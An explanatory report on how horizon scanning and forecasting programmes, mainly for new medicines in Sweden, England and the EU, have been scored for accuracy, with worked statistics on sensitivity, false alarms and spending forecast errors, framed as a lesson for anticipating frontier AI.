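# The track record of regulatory horizon scanning and what it implies for anticipating AI

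## What horizon scanning is and how its accuracy can be measured

Horizon scanning is a systematic search for early signs of developments that an organization may have to deal with. Medicines agencies, central banks, telecom regulators and government departments all do it, because firms usually know more than their regulators about what is coming. The OECD chapter *Regulating for the future* cites the ride-hailing company Uber, which upset taxi rules in cities around the world before regulators had planned for it. Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, raises the same difficulty at a faster pace. AI developers could help by briefing governments in confidence before release, but judging whether such briefings improve official forecasts requires a way to measure the accuracy of a warning.

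Several related activities are also called horizon scanning, though they produce different kinds of claim. Strategic foresight, which the OECD (2021) defines as the "structured and explicit exploration of multiple futures", usually uses a scan to build several scenarios and assess how present policy would fare in each. A forecast is a statement about a future event or quantity that someone can check against what happened. Early dialogue is a meeting or exchange between a developer and a regulator before any formal application or launch. It predicts nothing by itself, but a regulator can use what it learns in a scan or a forecast. Wintle, Kennicutt and Sutherland divide scanning itself into exploratory scanning, which looks for new issues, and issue-centred scanning, which watches known issues for further signs that they are emerging.

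### One scan, stage by stage

The European Medicines Agency (EMA), which assesses medicines for the European Union, runs a scan, a forecast and early dialogue side by side. *Horizon Scanning activities at EMA* (Cordò, Tognana and Ehmann, 2025) describes the scan in five stages.

1. Information scanning. Staff collect and screen items from news media, scientific papers, conferences, other bodies' reports and the agency's own committees. They add what developers have told the agency in early meetings, then curate and label the collection.
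2. Signal identification. Staff assess the curated items and decide which of them amount to a signal, an early sign of something that could bring new regulatory problems or public health benefits.
3. Signal prioritisation. They filter the signals, choose topics and find the resources to work on them.
4. Report drafting. They fix the scope of each topic, write a report and consult on it.
5. Dissemination. The agency publishes the report and follows it up with workshops, guidance and work plans.

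The published reports cover genome editing, faecal microbiota transplants, Alzheimer's disease, nanotechnology-based medicines and new approach methodologies (mainly alternatives to animal testing). They are meant to prepare Europe's medicines regulators for the next five to ten years. The agency makes its numerical forecasts separately, predicting how many applications for marketing approval it will receive over three years so that it can budget and assign experts.

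A signal can drop out at any of the first three stages. Published reports are enough to count false alarms, but they don't show whether the team never saw a missed development or saw it and rejected it. These failures need different fixes, so scoring a scan properly also requires dated records of the signals the team rejected.

### Which claims a scorer can check

Many practitioners dislike the idea of scoring their work for accuracy. At an October 2013 session of the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee (*Oral evidence*, 2013), the MP Graham Stringer asked three of them whether they went back to check the accuracy of their reports. Doug McKay of the oil company Shell answered that trying to predict the future was "inherently unproductive". He said that Shell writes scenarios to improve discussion, and that at least one of two fundamentally different scenarios must by definition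 turn out wrong. Huw Williams, a futures consultant, agreed that the value lay in the process.

The objection is sound for scenarios, because a set of scenarios claims only that each one is possible, and a single outcome can hardly refute that. But it doesn't apply to everything scanners produce. A team that picks five topics out of several hundred signals has claimed that those five deserve more attention than the rest, and events can support or undermine that claim. fp21's *How to Predict the Future in Foreign Policy*, a review of the evidence on prediction methods, gives a usable test, under which a question is resolvable if it has clear, observable criteria and a deadline. "Will more than 100,000 people be killed in this war in 2024?" passes, and "What's going to happen in this war?" doesn't. It is fair to mark a flag, a priority, a date or a sum of money against what happened, but unfair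 to mark a scenario or a recommendation as wrong because the future went another way.

Those four correspond to four abilities, and a team can be good at one and poor at another.

| Ability | Typical claim | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | This is coming | Sensitivity of the whole list of signals |
| Ranking importance | This matters more than that | Sensitivity, specificity and positive predictive value of the "high priority" label |
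| Dating arrival | It will launch in 2028 | Lead time; mean absolute error in months or years |
| Estimating effect | It will cost 40 million a year | Mean absolute error in money, patients or users |

For the first two abilities a scorer sorts every candidate into one of four boxes. Hits (*H*) are developments that the team flagged and that mattered. Misses (*M*) mattered, but the team had not flagged them. False alarms (*F*) are flagged developments that did not matter, and correct rejections (*C*) are unflagged ones that did not matter either. Then

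$$\text{sensitivity}=\frac{H}{H+M}\qquad \text{specificity}=\frac{C}{C+F}\qquad \text{positive predictive value}=\frac{H}{H+F}$$

Sensitivity alone is easy to cheat, since a team that flags everything scores 100%. Specificity and positive predictive value expose the trick.

For dates and sizes, with forecasts $f_i$ and actual values $a_i$ for $n$ developments,

$$\text{mean absolute error}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}|f_i-a_i|$$

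The absolute value bars matter because forecasts can be too late or too early. Japan's government has surveyed experts about future technology roughly every five years since 1971, using the Delphi method, in which respondents see a summary of the group's answers and may revise their own. Yokoo (2011), in *Have Past Foresight exercises been able to correctly indicate future directions?*, recounts that experts in one survey expected the cloning of livestock from body cells in 2015. Scientists announced Dolly the sheep in February 1997, just after the questionnaire, so the forecast was 18 years too late. Forecasts for preventing the spread of cancer were too early. The 1992 survey gave 2007, and every new survey has pushed the date back. Averaging the plain differences would let errors like these partly cancel. A development that has not arrived also has no final error yet, and leaving it out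 of the average makes the forecasts look more accurate than they were.

Lead time is the interval between a warning and the event it warns of. Williams told the MPs that a body should compare it with how quickly it can react. Six months' notice is plenty for a regulator that can act in three months but nearly useless for one that needs two years to write guidance.

### Why a good scan still raises many false alarms

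The base rate is the share of all candidates that turn out to matter. It tends to be low in horizon scanning, so more of the flagged candidates turn out not to matter than most people expect.

Take 1,000 candidate technologies, of which 20 will matter: a base rate of 2%. A team with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90% flags 16 of those 20. It also flags a tenth of the other 980, which is 98. The list therefore has 114 entries, and only 16 of them, or 14%, matter. Now let 200 of the 1,000 matter and keep the team's skill as it was. It gets 160 hits and 80 false alarms, and the positive predictive value jumps to 67%. In general, with sensitivity *s*, specificity *p* and base rate *b*,

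$$\text{positive predictive value}=\frac{s\,b}{s\,b+(1-p)(1-b)}$$

At a base rate of 2%, the team would need a specificity of about 98.4% before even half its list was right.

Overall accuracy, the share of all candidates that the team classified correctly, is misleading here because a team that flags nothing would score higher. It would classify 980 of 1,000 candidates correctly, compared with 898 for the team in the example.

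fp21 reports that a US Defense Department project for forecasting rebellions and other crises reached over 90% accuracy, but so did a naive model that always predicted no change for rare events such as rebellion. The naive model could not catch any changes, while the project's best model caught 56%. An older CIA-sponsored model ranked countries by their risk of collapse or civil war. When its makers flagged the riskiest fifth, the model caught 86% of the cases of instability over 1995–2004 and correctly left 81% of the stable cases unflagged. Even with these excellent figures, if 2 countries in 100 became unstable in a given year, only about one flagged country in twelve would have been among them. When researchers applied the model to 2005–2014, it caught just 35% of the cases, so a sensitivity measured in one period may not hold in the next.

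A list with 14% hits is still well worth making if a false alarm takes up a week of someone's reading and a miss leads to a crisis.

### Two obstacles to scoring

A warning can help prevent the event it describes. Suppose that the 16 hits in the example were all threats, and that the regulator acted in time to stop 8 of them. A scorer who looks only at what happened now counts 8 hits and 106 false alarms. The positive predictive value drops from 14% to 7%. Sensitivity drops from 80% to 67%, because 12 threats came true and the team had flagged 8 of them. Both measures fall even though the team did the same work and its warnings served their purpose.

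Foresight can also help bring about what it describes. Cassingena Harper (2013), in *Impact of technology foresight*, lists setting research priorities among the uses of foresight, and a technology that gets money because a panel named it has a better chance of being developed. Either effect distorts a score less when the event is outside the regulator's control. A scan has little influence over whether a company applies for approval of a drug, but more over whether a risky banking practice grows into a crisis.

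Sometimes a warning is correct but nobody acts on it. At the October hearing, the committee's chair asked whether the shortage of new antibiotics reflected poor scanning in the past. Williams thought it arguably did, but said the problem had been "on the radar" for years. The chair concluded that this looked like a failure to act. A score should therefore depend on what the scanning team flagged and when, not on how well the government coped.

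The other obstacle is deciding what "mattered". Japan's surveys are the best illustration, because Japan is the one country with decades of them to look back on. For the assessment that Yokoo describes, twelve expert panels sorted the topics of the first five surveys into fully realised, partially realised and not realised. They put about 70% in the first two groups together. *Study about the realization rate of the Delphi survey* (2011) gives the results for each survey some twenty years on:

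| Survey | Fully realised | Partially realised | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st (1971) | 28% | 36% | 64% |
| 2nd (1977) | 21% | 63% | 84% |
| 3rd (1982) | 20% | 51% | 71% |
| 4th (1987) | 16% | 55% | 71% |
| 5th (1992) | 10% | 58% | 68% |

The surveys got steadily less accurate on the strict count, but the fifth did slightly better than the first on the loose count. Most of the loose count consists of topics rated "partially" realised, meaning realised in some respects or from some points of view.

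The 70% measures only the share of listed topics that came about, which is a kind of positive predictive value. It leaves out important developments that the surveys never listed, so sensitivity cannot be calculated from it. The panels also did not compare predicted with actual years because, as Yokoo explains, it is often hard to pin down when a technology was realised. The accuracy of the predicted dates is therefore mostly unmeasured, even in the world's most thoroughly scored foresight programme.

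### How rarely governments check

Cassingena Harper reviewed national foresight programmes for the British innovation foundation Nesta and found that formal evaluations were few and limited in scope, and that checks of predictive accuracy were "very rare". One reason is that the programmes look so far ahead. Japan was the exception, and its evaluations have continued with another twenty-year assessment by Kuroki and Yokoo (2023), *Evaluation of long-term perspectives on S&T*.

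The UK Government's 2012 *Review of Cross-Government Horizon Scanning* examined how departments used scanning and how to make them use it better. It named about twenty bodies that scanned regularly, and found that their teams often chose their own topics with little idea of who would use the results. Reports were long and seldom drew out implications for policy, and departments duplicated one another's work. The review proposed organisational remedies: the Cabinet Secretary, the country's most senior civil servant, as champion, two senior committees, and a secretariat of three or four people. Its main text does not compare any past scan with what happened, or recommend that anyone do so. The review assumes that scanning does more good than harm, provided it informs decisions.

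Its author, Jon Day, told the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee in December 2013 that a senior academic had reckoned British governments had tried to revive scanning nine or ten times since the 1950s, and "they had all failed" (*Oral evidence*, 2013). Day's measure of success for the new attempt was its impact on policy and strategy. This is a reasonable aim for a civil servant, but it doesn't measure accuracy, since a false alarm can change policy just as a true one can. Five months later the committee found "substantial weaknesses" in the programme and complained mainly about secrecy and the absence of outside views (UK Parliament, *Flawed 'horizon scanning' programme an 'echo chamber' for Government views*, 2014).

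The wider literature is no more reassuring. *Features of effective systemic foresight in governments around the world* (2021), a study commissioned by the UK Government, describes a "limited evidence base" on the impact of foresight. *APF Foresight Evaluation Task Force Report* (Gardner, Abdullah and colleagues, 2022), written for the Association of Professional Futurists, estimates that 30% of the association's members evaluated their work in 2021, based on a survey that 117 of about 500 members answered. The true share may be lower, if people who care about evaluation were more likely to reply. The 30% also includes members whose evaluation was asking whether a workshop went well. Of the answers on what made evaluation hard, about 35% cited a lack of resources such as staff time and money, nearly a third cited technical problems such as the difficulty of measuring an effect, and 10% cited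 clients' lack of interest in what the work had achieved.

fp21 went through more than 100 books and articles and found strong evidence for forecasting, both by trained people and by statistical models, and little for foresight. One of the better results in foresight's favour comes from 70 firms. Those whose foresight effort in 2008 matched their needs had an average profitability of 16% in 2015, against 10% for firms that did somewhat too little or too much. That is suggestive, though well-run firms may simply be good at both. fp21 calls the gap in the evidence "a yellow light, not a red one", which seems right: nobody has shown that scanning fails, because hardly anyone has looked.

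Some past scans would be easy to check. In 2009 an EU exercise drew 370 specific issues from expert reports and had 270 outside experts rate them for relevance, novelty and probability. The experts thought a worldwide spread of surveillance sensors by 2020 was likely and a major war by 2020 was unlikely. In 2021, someone could have checked which of these predictions had come true. The early assessment that fp21 describes reported that participants were satisfied, that the recommendations had been useful in discussions at the European Commission, and that a Commission policy paper had cited the final report.

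## Spotting important new medicines before approval

Medicine is the main exception to this neglect. Since 2004, researchers have checked several programmes that scan for new medicines against what happened later, and two of them published enough figures to count hits, misses, false alarms and correct rejections. The programmes are very good at noticing new medicines but much worse at picking the important ones.

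### Who scans, and for whom

A licensing agency such as the EMA decides whether a medicine is safe and effective enough to sell. It does its own scanning, but a single medicine is unlikely to surprise it because the company has to apply for approval. Surprises are a bigger problem for health services and insurers, which have to find the money, prepare hospitals and decide whether the medicine is worth its price. They, or institutes working for them, do most of the scanning for individual medicines. Specialists call such a programme an early awareness and alert system, because spotting a medicine is only its first job. According to *The Early Awareness and Alert System in Sweden*, the unit running it must also filter and rank what it finds, predict the effects and tell the people who decide.

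The hepatitis C drug sofosbuvir (brand name Sovaldi) made many governments want a horizon scanning system. Vogler recounts in *Ready for the future?* that the drug arrived rather unexpectedly in 2014 at a very high price, and that policy-makers openly admitted they had not been prepared. Yet in a survey of officials from 44 countries in the World Health Organization's European region, Vogler found that by 2019 only six countries scanned systematically for at least some new medicines: Iceland, Italy, the Netherlands, Norway, Sweden and the UK. Four more did some scanning, and 34 reported none as part of their medicines policy. Vogler thinks the likely reason is that scanning takes a lot of staff and money.

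The programmes differ mainly in how far ahead they look and whom they ask. The table below combines Vogler's descriptions with those in three other sources. *Horizon scanning for pharmaceuticals* (Lepage-Nefkens, Douw and colleagues, 2017), prepared for the Belgian health authorities, compares programmes across countries. *Closing the loop between horizon scanning and health technology assessment* (Khan, Gonzalez-Moral and colleagues, 2023) describes the English system, and *Pre-reimbursement* covers Austria.

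| Country | Timing relative to expected approval | Main sources |
|---|---|---|
| England | Finds medicines 3 to 5 years ahead; sends a briefing 17 to 20 months ahead (up to 24 since November 2021) | Trial registries, news, company meetings, a confidential company database |
| Italy | Reports at 36, 18 and 12 months ahead | Published material; no contact with companies |
| Netherlands | About 2 years ahead | At first, mainly other countries' scanning units |
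| Sweden | Starts filtering 1 to 2 years ahead; reports about 6 months ahead | Other agencies, company hearings and websites |
| Austria (cancer only) | Up to 3 months after approval | Mostly phase III trials, the large late-stage ones |

Austria's programme has a modest aim. It gives hospitals a reliable summary of the evidence around the time a cancer drug arrives, so it can wait for the big trials. LBI-HTA's *Horizon scanning in oncology*, the programme's own page, counts 91 such assessments between 2009 and 2019. Norway is unusual because its licensing agency writes the scanning notices for medicines, which a committee of payers uses to choose what sort of assessment each medicine gets.

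Lepage-Nefkens and colleagues describe timing as a trade-off, because the earlier a unit looks, the less certain its information is. The Dutch list of 2015 shows the drawback of looking late. They wanted examples at least twelve months from approval for a trial run in Belgium, but most of the medicines on the list were already on sale or close to it.

### From a long list to a short one

A scanning unit starts with sources close to the developer, such as the company itself, patent applications and clinical trial registries. It adds regulators, clinical experts, conference proceedings and commercial websites, which usually have the information later. Some units also copy from one another, which saves work but carries over any gaps.

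The unit then filters out whatever falls outside its job. Lepage-Nefkens and colleagues summarise the usual criteria as whether the technology matters to this health system, whether it is new or a known product for a new use, whether it will reach the market within the period of interest, and whether it could have a sizeable financial, clinical or organisational effect. The unit's staff, outside experts or the payers then rank the remaining technologies to decide which deserve a full report. They may score each candidate, vote, or talk until they agree.

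The Dutch system of the time had the most explicit rule. It gave each medicine a traffic light on three scales:

| Light | Cost per patient per year | Total cost per year | Possible growth in patient numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | Up to €15,000 | Up to €10 million | None |
| Amber | €15,000 to €50,000 | €10 to €40 million | Up to double |
| Red | Over €50,000 | Over €40 million | More than double |

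An amber light on one scale was enough to mark a medicine as a possible financial risk. A drug costing €20,000 per patient a year for 300 patients, with no expected growth, would be marked even though its total cost was only €6 million. This rule catches more of the expensive medicines than one that requires amber on every scale, but it also marks more that turn out to be cheap. The round published in December 2015 marked 28 products.

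Most units rank by looser criteria than these. Sweden's unit considers the number of patients, the burden of the disease, the budget, the expected benefit and the degree of innovation, as well as safety, media interest and legal or ethical questions. This breadth makes the rankings hard to score, because no single outcome captures all the reasons a medicine can deserve its place on the list.

### The British test of 2004

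Simpson, Hyde and colleagues (2004), in *Assessing the accuracy of forecasting*, reported the first quantitative check of such a programme. They evaluated the UK's National Horizon Scanning Centre as if it were a medical test. They compared its predictions of which new health technologies would have a significant impact with experts' judgements of how large the impact had been three to five years later.

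| Measure | Result | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 71% | 36% to 92% |
| Specificity | 73% | 64% to 80% |
| Positive predictive value | 14% | 6% to 30% |
| Negative predictive value | 98% | 92% to 99% |

Negative predictive value is the share of unflagged technologies that indeed did not matter. The results also reveal how rare the important technologies were. Turning round the formula for positive predictive value (*PPV*), with sensitivity *s*, specificity *p* and base rate *b*, gives

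$$\frac{b}{1-b}=\frac{PPV}{1-PPV}\times\frac{1-p}{s}=\frac{0.14}{0.86}\times\frac{0.27}{0.71}\approx 0.062$$

and so a base rate of about 5.8%. Roughly one technology in seventeen mattered.

Given the base rate, the negative predictive value of 98% is less impressive than it sounds, and the positive predictive value of 14% is less poor. A centre that dismissed every technology would have been right about 94% of the time, and one that picked technologies at random would have been right about 6% of the time.

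A table of about 118 technologies, with 5 hits, 2 misses, 30 false alarms and 81 correct rejections, reproduces all four percentages. These counts are a reconstruction, but 5 out of 7 also gives almost exactly the reported interval around sensitivity, 36% to 92%. One more hit would have raised sensitivity to 86%, and one fewer would have cut it to 57%. The British test is therefore weak evidence of how many important technologies the centre caught. It is stronger evidence on false alarms, where the numbers are larger.

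Simpson and colleagues called this level of accuracy acceptable, but warned that early alerts may reduce a technology's impact and that expert opinion was an imperfect standard. Another reason for caution is that all five authors worked at the University of Birmingham, which housed the centre.

*Analyzing 10 years of early awareness and alert activity* (Packer, Fung and Stevens, 2012) evaluated the same centre by a different standard. It covered only medicines and used the databases of the centre's users and foreign partners as a proxy for the list of drugs likely to matter. This method doesn't rely on experts' memories, and it lets researchers examine identification and filtering separately. But scanning units read each other's work. Lepage-Nefkens and colleagues note that members of EuroScan, the international network of such units, used its shared database mainly to find candidates for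 their own lists. A drug that every unit overlooked would therefore not be counted as a miss.

### Sweden's 253 medicines, scored by sales

A later evaluation of Sweden's early awareness system used sales figures, which avoid both problems because they depend on neither memory nor other scanners. The evaluators knew the system well but had taken no part in choosing medicines for it.

The study started with all 462 products that the EMA had authorised or refused from 2010 to 2015, and added 64 whose makers had withdrawn the application. Removing generics, vaccines and old substances for familiar uses left 253 products. The Swedish unit had identified all of them and had given 71 priority, meaning that it had written an early assessment report on each.

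A medicine counted as important if its Swedish sales passed €4 million, about 0.1% of the country's yearly spending on medicines, in its second year on the market. Only 21 medicines met this threshold.

| | Sales above €4 million | Sales below €4 million | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Given priority | 16 | 55 | 71 |
| Not given priority | 5 | 177 | 182 |
| Total | 21 | 232 | 253 |

All the measures follow from these cells:

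- sensitivity is 16/21, or 76%;
- specificity is 177/232, also 76%;
- positive predictive value is 16/71, or 23%;
- negative predictive value is 177/182, or 97%;
- the base rate is 21/253, or 8%.

The Swedish unit did about as well as the British centre. A medicine on its priority list was 2.7 times as likely to sell heavily as one picked at random. The corresponding figure for the British list, based on reconstructed counts, was 2.4. This agreement is somewhat reassuring because the two tests used quite different standards of importance, but neither figure is precise. The Swedish test had only 21 high sellers, so the 95% interval for its sensitivity runs from about 53% to 92%.

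The results also depend on the definition of "important". The evaluators varied the threshold between €2 million and €8 million, tried using third-year sales and analysed subgroups. Sensitivity fell to 65% at the lowest threshold and reached 100% for cancer and immune-system drugs. Positive predictive value ranged from 12% to 35%.

The 76% understates how well the unit did, because it knew about all 21 high sellers and deliberately left five off its list. It skipped those five because it had already prioritized a similar medicine or because one was already on the market. Two of them were the hepatitis C drugs Daklinza and Harvoni, which followed Sovaldi, the drug that caught policy-makers elsewhere unprepared. The unit had already chosen Sovaldi for a report, and the regions would have learned little from two more reports on the same kind of treatment. The 76% reflects how the unit used its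 analysts' time, not which medicines it had noticed.

The 55 false alarms are also less of a problem than they look. The unit gave priority to the obesity drug Qsiva because of the number of possible patients, safety questions and the media attention it expected. It chose Zinplava, an antibody against the toxins of a gut infection, because the approach was new. Sales do not measure either kind of importance. Some medicines also sell slowly at first, and a report may reduce sales if it leads a region to advise against the drug. Finally, a false alarm takes little work. The unit wrote 71 reports in six years, about one a month, or between four and five for every high seller it caught. Each of those medicines cost Sweden over €4 million in a single year.

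The reports' weakness is their short lead time. The median report appeared 87 days before approval, and a quarter appeared fewer than 40 days before. The median is well short of the six months that Vogler gives as the system's normal timing, though Vogler describes a later period. Three months may be enough for a region to adjust a budget or draft advice to hospitals, but not for England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which decides whether the health service should pay for a medicine and needs at least 245 days for a standard appraisal.

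### What earlier notice costs

England shows the other side of the trade-off. The Innovation Observatory at Newcastle University now does its scanning and sends NICE a briefing on each "topic", meaning a medicine for a particular use. Khan and colleagues, who work at the Observatory, checked the status in November 2021 of all 693 topics it had submitted between April 2017 and October 2021.

| Status in November 2021 | Topics | Share |
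|---|---|---|
| NICE still defining the question | 137 | 20% |
| Appraisal proposed | 149 | 21% |
| Appraisal in progress | 133 | 19% |
| Guidance published | 70 | 10% |
| Suspended or terminated | 137 | 20% |
| Sent back for more monitoring | 27 | 4% |
| Not given priority | 40 | 6% |

NICE gave priority to 94% of the topics that the Observatory submitted. This figure measures only how often the Observatory and NICE agreed on what NICE should look at, so it is not a positive predictive value. The study can't be used to calculate sensitivity either, because it has no list of the topics that the Observatory should have submitted.

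The 20% of topics that stopped are more useful to look at. In 30% of those cases the company had given up seeking approval, and in another 24% it had not supplied NICE with evidence. Another 14% stopped because of trial problems, mostly a failure to meet the main goal. The companies made these decisions after the Observatory had sent its briefing, and its scanning does not routinely pick them up. A further 27 topics went back for monitoring, usually because they had arrived too early.

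Comparing the 70 published appraisals with the 137 that stopped would be too harsh. A company can abandon a medicine quickly, while an appraisal takes most of a year, so an early count picks up failures sooner than successes. The 20% figure is a minimum, because some of the topics still in progress will have stopped since. Even so, the contrast with Sweden fits the trade-off between reporting early and reporting with less uncertainty. About 10% of the Swedish priority medicines never won approval, and the Swedish unit reported on them much later, when less was uncertain.

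### Why so few medicines escape notice

Noticing all 253 products is easier than it sounds. Before a company can sell a new medicine in Europe, it must test it in people, normally over several years in increasingly large trials. These trials need hospitals and volunteers, and registries list them. The company must then apply to a regulator, whose decision marks the exact date the medicine arrives. A horizon scanner who reads the registries regularly will see nearly every candidate long before that date.

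Companies also have reasons to disclose the medicines they are developing. They announce results to investors, and in England, according to Lepage-Nefkens and colleagues, a medicine must enter the scanning system before it can enter the reimbursement process. When a company would not discuss its plans, the Observatory estimated them from the trial's phase, location and completion date. Public information was enough to show that a medicine was coming, but only the company knew whether and when it would apply.

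The Swedish test excluded new uses of medicines already on sale, which are less visible and make up a large part of the work. In England, 85% of the 52 single-medicine topics that had reached published guidance concerned an existing medicine with a new use, a new stage of disease or a new place in the order of treatment. The Swedish unit wrote reports on such uses too, but nobody has checked whether it found them all.

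Experts forecast less accurately when they have no development pipeline to examine. Shekelle and Goldman (2018), in *Development of a Group Judgment Process for Forecasts of Health Care Innovations*, checked two American panels' 2001 estimates of the chance that each of 17 innovations for Alzheimer's disease and heart disease would be in widespread use within 20 years. In 2017 and 2018 new panels, which included some of the original members, judged 15 of the 17 forecasts close to correct or at least right in direction.

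That score overstates how well the panels forecast. The 2001 Alzheimer's panel gave every innovation less than a 50% chance, so its forecasts were correct largely because nothing arrived. The heart disease panel was certain that magnetic resonance imaging would replace the usual X-ray of the heart's arteries, and it did not. The panels also missed three breakthroughs: better brain imaging for Alzheimer's, a pacing treatment for heart failure, and transcatheter valve replacement, in which doctors thread a new heart valve through a blood vessel instead of opening the chest. The reviewers counted an omission in heart disease only if two-thirds of them agreed on it. A class of new blood-thinning drugs fell just short of two-thirds, so a looser rule would have added at least one important group of medicines to the misses.

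Within a decade, the valve was on a scanner's list. ECRI, an American non-profit, published forecasts between 2007 and 2010 about the valve, single-room proton therapy, a new form of breast X-ray and robot-assisted cancer surgery. It later reviewed those forecasts in a study co-written by its president, Jeffrey Lerner (ECRI Institute, 2015). Of 20 early predictions about the four technologies, 15 still held when ECRI compared them with its own updates from 2013 and 2014. The five errors all concerned two of the technologies, and ECRI concluded that forecasters should revise their forecasts more often.

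The 75% is weak evidence because ECRI judged its own predictions against its own later opinion, on four technologies that are all devices or procedures. The study also covers only technologies that ECRI was already following, so it doesn't show how many ECRI overlooked. By then, the question for the valve had changed from whether anyone would think of it to how widely hospitals would use it. In 2010, ECRI began a five-year scan for a US federal health research agency, during which it monitored more than 2,500 technologies and other interventions, according to its *Horizon Scanning*.

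### Europe's systems in 2026

Since 2019, much of the new effort in Europe has gone into shared systems, so that each country doesn't have to read the same registries. Eight countries (Belgium, Denmark, Ireland, the Netherlands, Norway, Portugal, Sweden and Switzerland) founded the International Horizon Scanning Initiative (IHSI) in October 2019. Its database combines automated collection with human checking, according to IHSI's *Quality Management*. In June 2025, IHSI announced a study of whether it could also cover medical devices.

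National scanning continues alongside it. England's Observatory has extended its search to trials in Australia, Japan, New Zealand and Singapore to keep up with changes in British licensing. *Adapting To Change* (Khan, Gonzalez-Moral and colleagues, 2025) describes how it now gathers and sifts part of its material automatically. The Observatory also shares a confidential live dashboard with NICE.

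The EU has gone further and made joint scanning a legal task. Its regulation on health technology assessment, the comparison of a treatment's benefits with those of existing care, has applied since 12 January 2025 (Spony, 2026). National bodies now produce joint clinical assessments, which are single European reviews of the evidence on a new medicine. Under the same law, a subgroup of national experts reports on emerging technologies that could have a major impact. These reports must estimate the clinical, organisational and financial consequences, according to EUPATI, a European organisation that trains patients to take part in medicines research (*Horizon Scanning work according to the HTAR*).

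None of these joint systems has a published accuracy study like Sweden's, and such studies are hard to compare because, as *Reporting Horizon Scanning Studies* (2026) points out, the field has no standard way to report how a scan found and ranked its candidates. One early figure does allow a rough check. The group that runs the joint assessments estimated that it would start about 50 on medicines in 2026. Becaris Publishing reports that the estimate drew on the EMA, IHSI and the new subgroup, which are probably the best sources available. Ten assessments were already under way when the group adopted its programme, according to a notice from CEORL-HNS, a confederation of European ear, nose and throat specialists. *Update from the European Commission on the HTA Regulation* (Barbuto, 2026), presented at an EMA meeting, put the total at 18 by late June 2026.

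At most eight had therefore started in roughly the first half of the year, compared with the 50 expected for the full year. Barbuto still expected a steep rise in 2026, based on the letters of intent in which companies tell the EMA when they plan to apply. Late applications are one plausible reason for the slow start, though the group may also have misjudged how many medicines the law covers.

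## Forecasting the use and cost of new medicines

After a health service spots a new medicine, it still has to decide how much money to set aside for it, which depends on how many patients will get it, how soon and at what price. Sweden is a good place to test spending forecasts because its scanning unit had noticed every new medicine that later sold heavily, so errors in the forecasts must come mostly from something other than missed medicines.

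### Stockholm's model, step by step

Region Stockholm pays for the medicines of 2.3 million people, in and out of hospital. Early in most years, its analysts publish a forecast for that year and the next. *Forecasting drug utilization and expenditure in a metropolitan health region* (Wettermark, Persson and colleagues, 2010) describes the method.

1. The analysts sort all medicines into therapeutic groups, such as antivirals or antidepressants.
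2. For each group they fit a straight line to the past four years of spending and extend it by two years. They make no separate allowance for ageing or population growth, since the past trend already contains both.
3. They adjust the line for events that the past four years cannot reveal, such as a patent about to expire.
4. They take the figures to 23 expert groups, each with hospital specialists, a general practitioner, a clinical pharmacologist and a pharmacist, and revise them.

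For the 2010 forecast the analysts used these adjustments:

| Event | Adjustment to spending |
|---|---|
| Patent expires and cheap copies arrive | 50% lower for that drug in the first year |
| National agency reviews price or coverage | 0 to 20% lower |
| New medicine, or new use for an old one | Higher, by an amount estimated case by case |
| New treatment guidelines | Up to 5% a year either way |
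| Reforms of access to care | Up to 3% a year higher |

For a new medicine, they estimated the likely price, the number of eligible patients and the speed of uptake. In effect,

$$\text{cost in a year}=\text{price per patient}\times\text{eligible patients}\times\text{share treated that year}$$

Stockholm's spending on angiotensin receptor blockers, a class of blood pressure drugs, rose from 185 million kronor in 2007 to 204 million in 2009. The analysts adjusted this trend because the patent on one of the drugs, losartan, was about to expire and Sweden had restricted reimbursement to patients who could not tolerate an older class of drug. They forecast a fall to 157 million in 2010. Across all medicines, they expected spending to grow by 2% in 2010 and 4% in 2011, from 6.9 billion kronor in 2009.

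### Ten years of forecasts against the outcome

*Forecasting drug utilization and expenditure* (Linnér, Eriksson and colleagues, 2020) compared the forecasts made between 2007 and 2018 with actual spending. Two of the four authors had helped to design the model. Its forecasts of annual growth ranged from 2% to 8%, and the mean absolute error was 1.9 percentage points. The same-year forecast was exactly right in 2011, more than 4 points too high in 2013 and 4 points too low in 2014.

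An error of 1.9 points is small relative to the whole budget, about 130 million kronor of the 2009 total, but large relative to the 2 to 8% growth the analysts were trying to predict. Linnér and colleagues also measured how much of the variation in actual spending growth the forecasts explained (R²), for the whole budget and for 106 therapeutic groups separately.

| | Forecast for the same year | Forecast for the next year |
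|---|---|---|
| Whole budget: variation explained | 34% | None |
| Separate groups: variation explained | 58% | 5% |
| Separate groups: actual change per extra million forecast | 1.03 million | 0.24 million |

The result for the whole budget rests on about ten forecasts, too few to establish that the same-year forecasts were truly better. The group results rest on 818 combinations of group and year, and the difference there is clear. For each extra million kronor of growth that the analysts forecast in a group for the next year, actual growth was only about a quarter of a million kronor higher on average.

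The "same-year" forecasts also had a short lead time, since the 2010 report came out in March and the 2019 report in May. Linnér and colleagues did not test the model against a naive rule, such as assuming average growth every year. Such a rule would probably have forecast the next year's total about as well.

Linnér and colleagues found no trend in accuracy over the decade and concluded that the analysts' accumulated experience had not made the forecasts more accurate. They suspected that part of the reason was poor information about when patents would expire and when new medicines would launch. They saw no value in forecasting more than two years ahead.

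Twelve groups had at least one error above 25 million kronor. The forecast was too high in seven of them and too low in five, so the analysts had no strong habit of erring in one direction. Linnér and colleagues could explain several of the errors afterwards:

| Group and year | Error (million kronor) | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Antivirals, 2014 | 164 too low | Hepatitis C medicines spread very fast |
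| TNF inhibitors (for rheumatoid arthritis and similar diseases), 2017 | 62 too high | Doctors accepted cheaper copies more readily than expected, and a price review cut costs |
| Multiple sclerosis medicines, 2016 | 39 too high | Doctors used an older cancer drug, rituximab, instead of most of the new medicines |
| Perfusion solutions, 2013 | 36 too high | A change in hospital supply margins lowered spending |
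| Antipsychotics, 2012 | 29 too low | Patients moved to a long-acting version still under patent |

### Hepatitis C: one set of medicines, two opposite errors

The 2014 forecast for antivirals was 164 million kronor (about €15 million) too low, an error more than twice the size of the next largest. On a budget of roughly 7 billion kronor, it accounts for more than half of that year's 4-point miss. Poor scanning cannot be blamed for the error, because the analysts knew that sofosbuvir existed, what it treated and that it was arriving. The 2010 forecast had already listed its class, polymerase inhibitors for hepatitis C, among the drugs in development, and European regulators approved sofosbuvir in January 2014, around the time Stockholm normally prepares its forecast.

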